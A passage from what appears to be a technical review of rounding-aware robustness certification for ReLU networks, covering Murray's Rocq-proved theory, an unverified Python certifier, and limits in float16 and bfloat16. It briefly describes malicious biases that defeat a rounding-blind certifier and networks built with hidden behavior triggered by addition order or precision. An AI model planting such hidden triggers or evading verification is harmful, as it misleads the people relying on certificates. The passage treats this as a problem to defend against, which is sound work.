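Murray proved the method's numbered theorems in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step. The proofs assume that the spectral norm exists and has nine standard properties, such as the triangle inequality. The certifier that produced the results above is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which nobody has formally verified. Its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the Dafny certifier's outputs on three models, but there is no verified program to compare the rounding part with. Generative AI wrote much of the Rocq and Python code under Murray's direction. Rocq would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but trust in the definitions and the Python program depends on Murray's own audit.

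A reviewer must therefore choose between the Dafny certifier, a verified program that ignores rounding in the network, and Murray's certifier, an unverified program based on a verified theory of rounding. Murray's is the better choice for weights from an unknown source, because the malicious biases defeat the Dafny certifier even when it works exactly as specified.

The theory also assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest representable number and keeps very small results. TensorFlow breaks this assumption in float32 by replacing such results with zero, so Murray ran the models with a separate program. A pen-and-paper extension of the theory covers this behavior with negligible overhead, but it has not been checked in Rocq. The theory does not cover fused operations or special hardware instructions either. Szász and colleagues, cited by Murray, built networks with hidden behavior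 that appears only when the software adds numbers in a certain order or at a certain precision. A certificate should therefore specify the software and number format it applies to.

The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory also covers other activations that act on one component at a time and cause no rounding, such as the absolute value. It doesn't cover MaxMin, which causes no rounding but acts on pairs of components. Murray expects convolutions to fit the theory unchanged, but expects residual connections to need an extra term because they introduce rounding that the theory doesn't account for. For now, the networks with the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have no certificates that account for rounding.

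### Low-precision training and inference

Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, because LipNeXt uses reduced precision to limit the compute needed for training. Part of this concern is easy to address, because the constant depends only on the finished weights, however training produced them. LipNeXt's learned matrices are ordinary square matrices, so Gram iteration can bound their norms. Compressing the weights to fewer bits later would create a new network, whose norms would need to be computed again.

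Low-precision inference is a harder problem. Neither Murray's certifier nor the generous version of GPUPoly certified any input in float16, where u is 2⁻¹¹. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 3072 inputs, κ is about 3.5, compared with 0.0002 in float32. The error bound is then larger than the values it applies to, so the certifier rejects the model. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format, u is 2⁻⁸, and a layer with only 256 inputs is enough for the certifier to reject the model.

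These bounds assume that the program also adds in 16 bits. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in float32, which Murray leaves to future work to model. Modeling this should tighten the bounds a great deal, because the product of two float16 numbers fits into float32 without rounding and the additions then cause only float32-sized errors. Storing values in float16 would still add error. A CIFAR-10 input has a typical length of about 29, and rounding it to float16 can move it by up to 0.014, a tenth of the standard radius, before the first layer runs.
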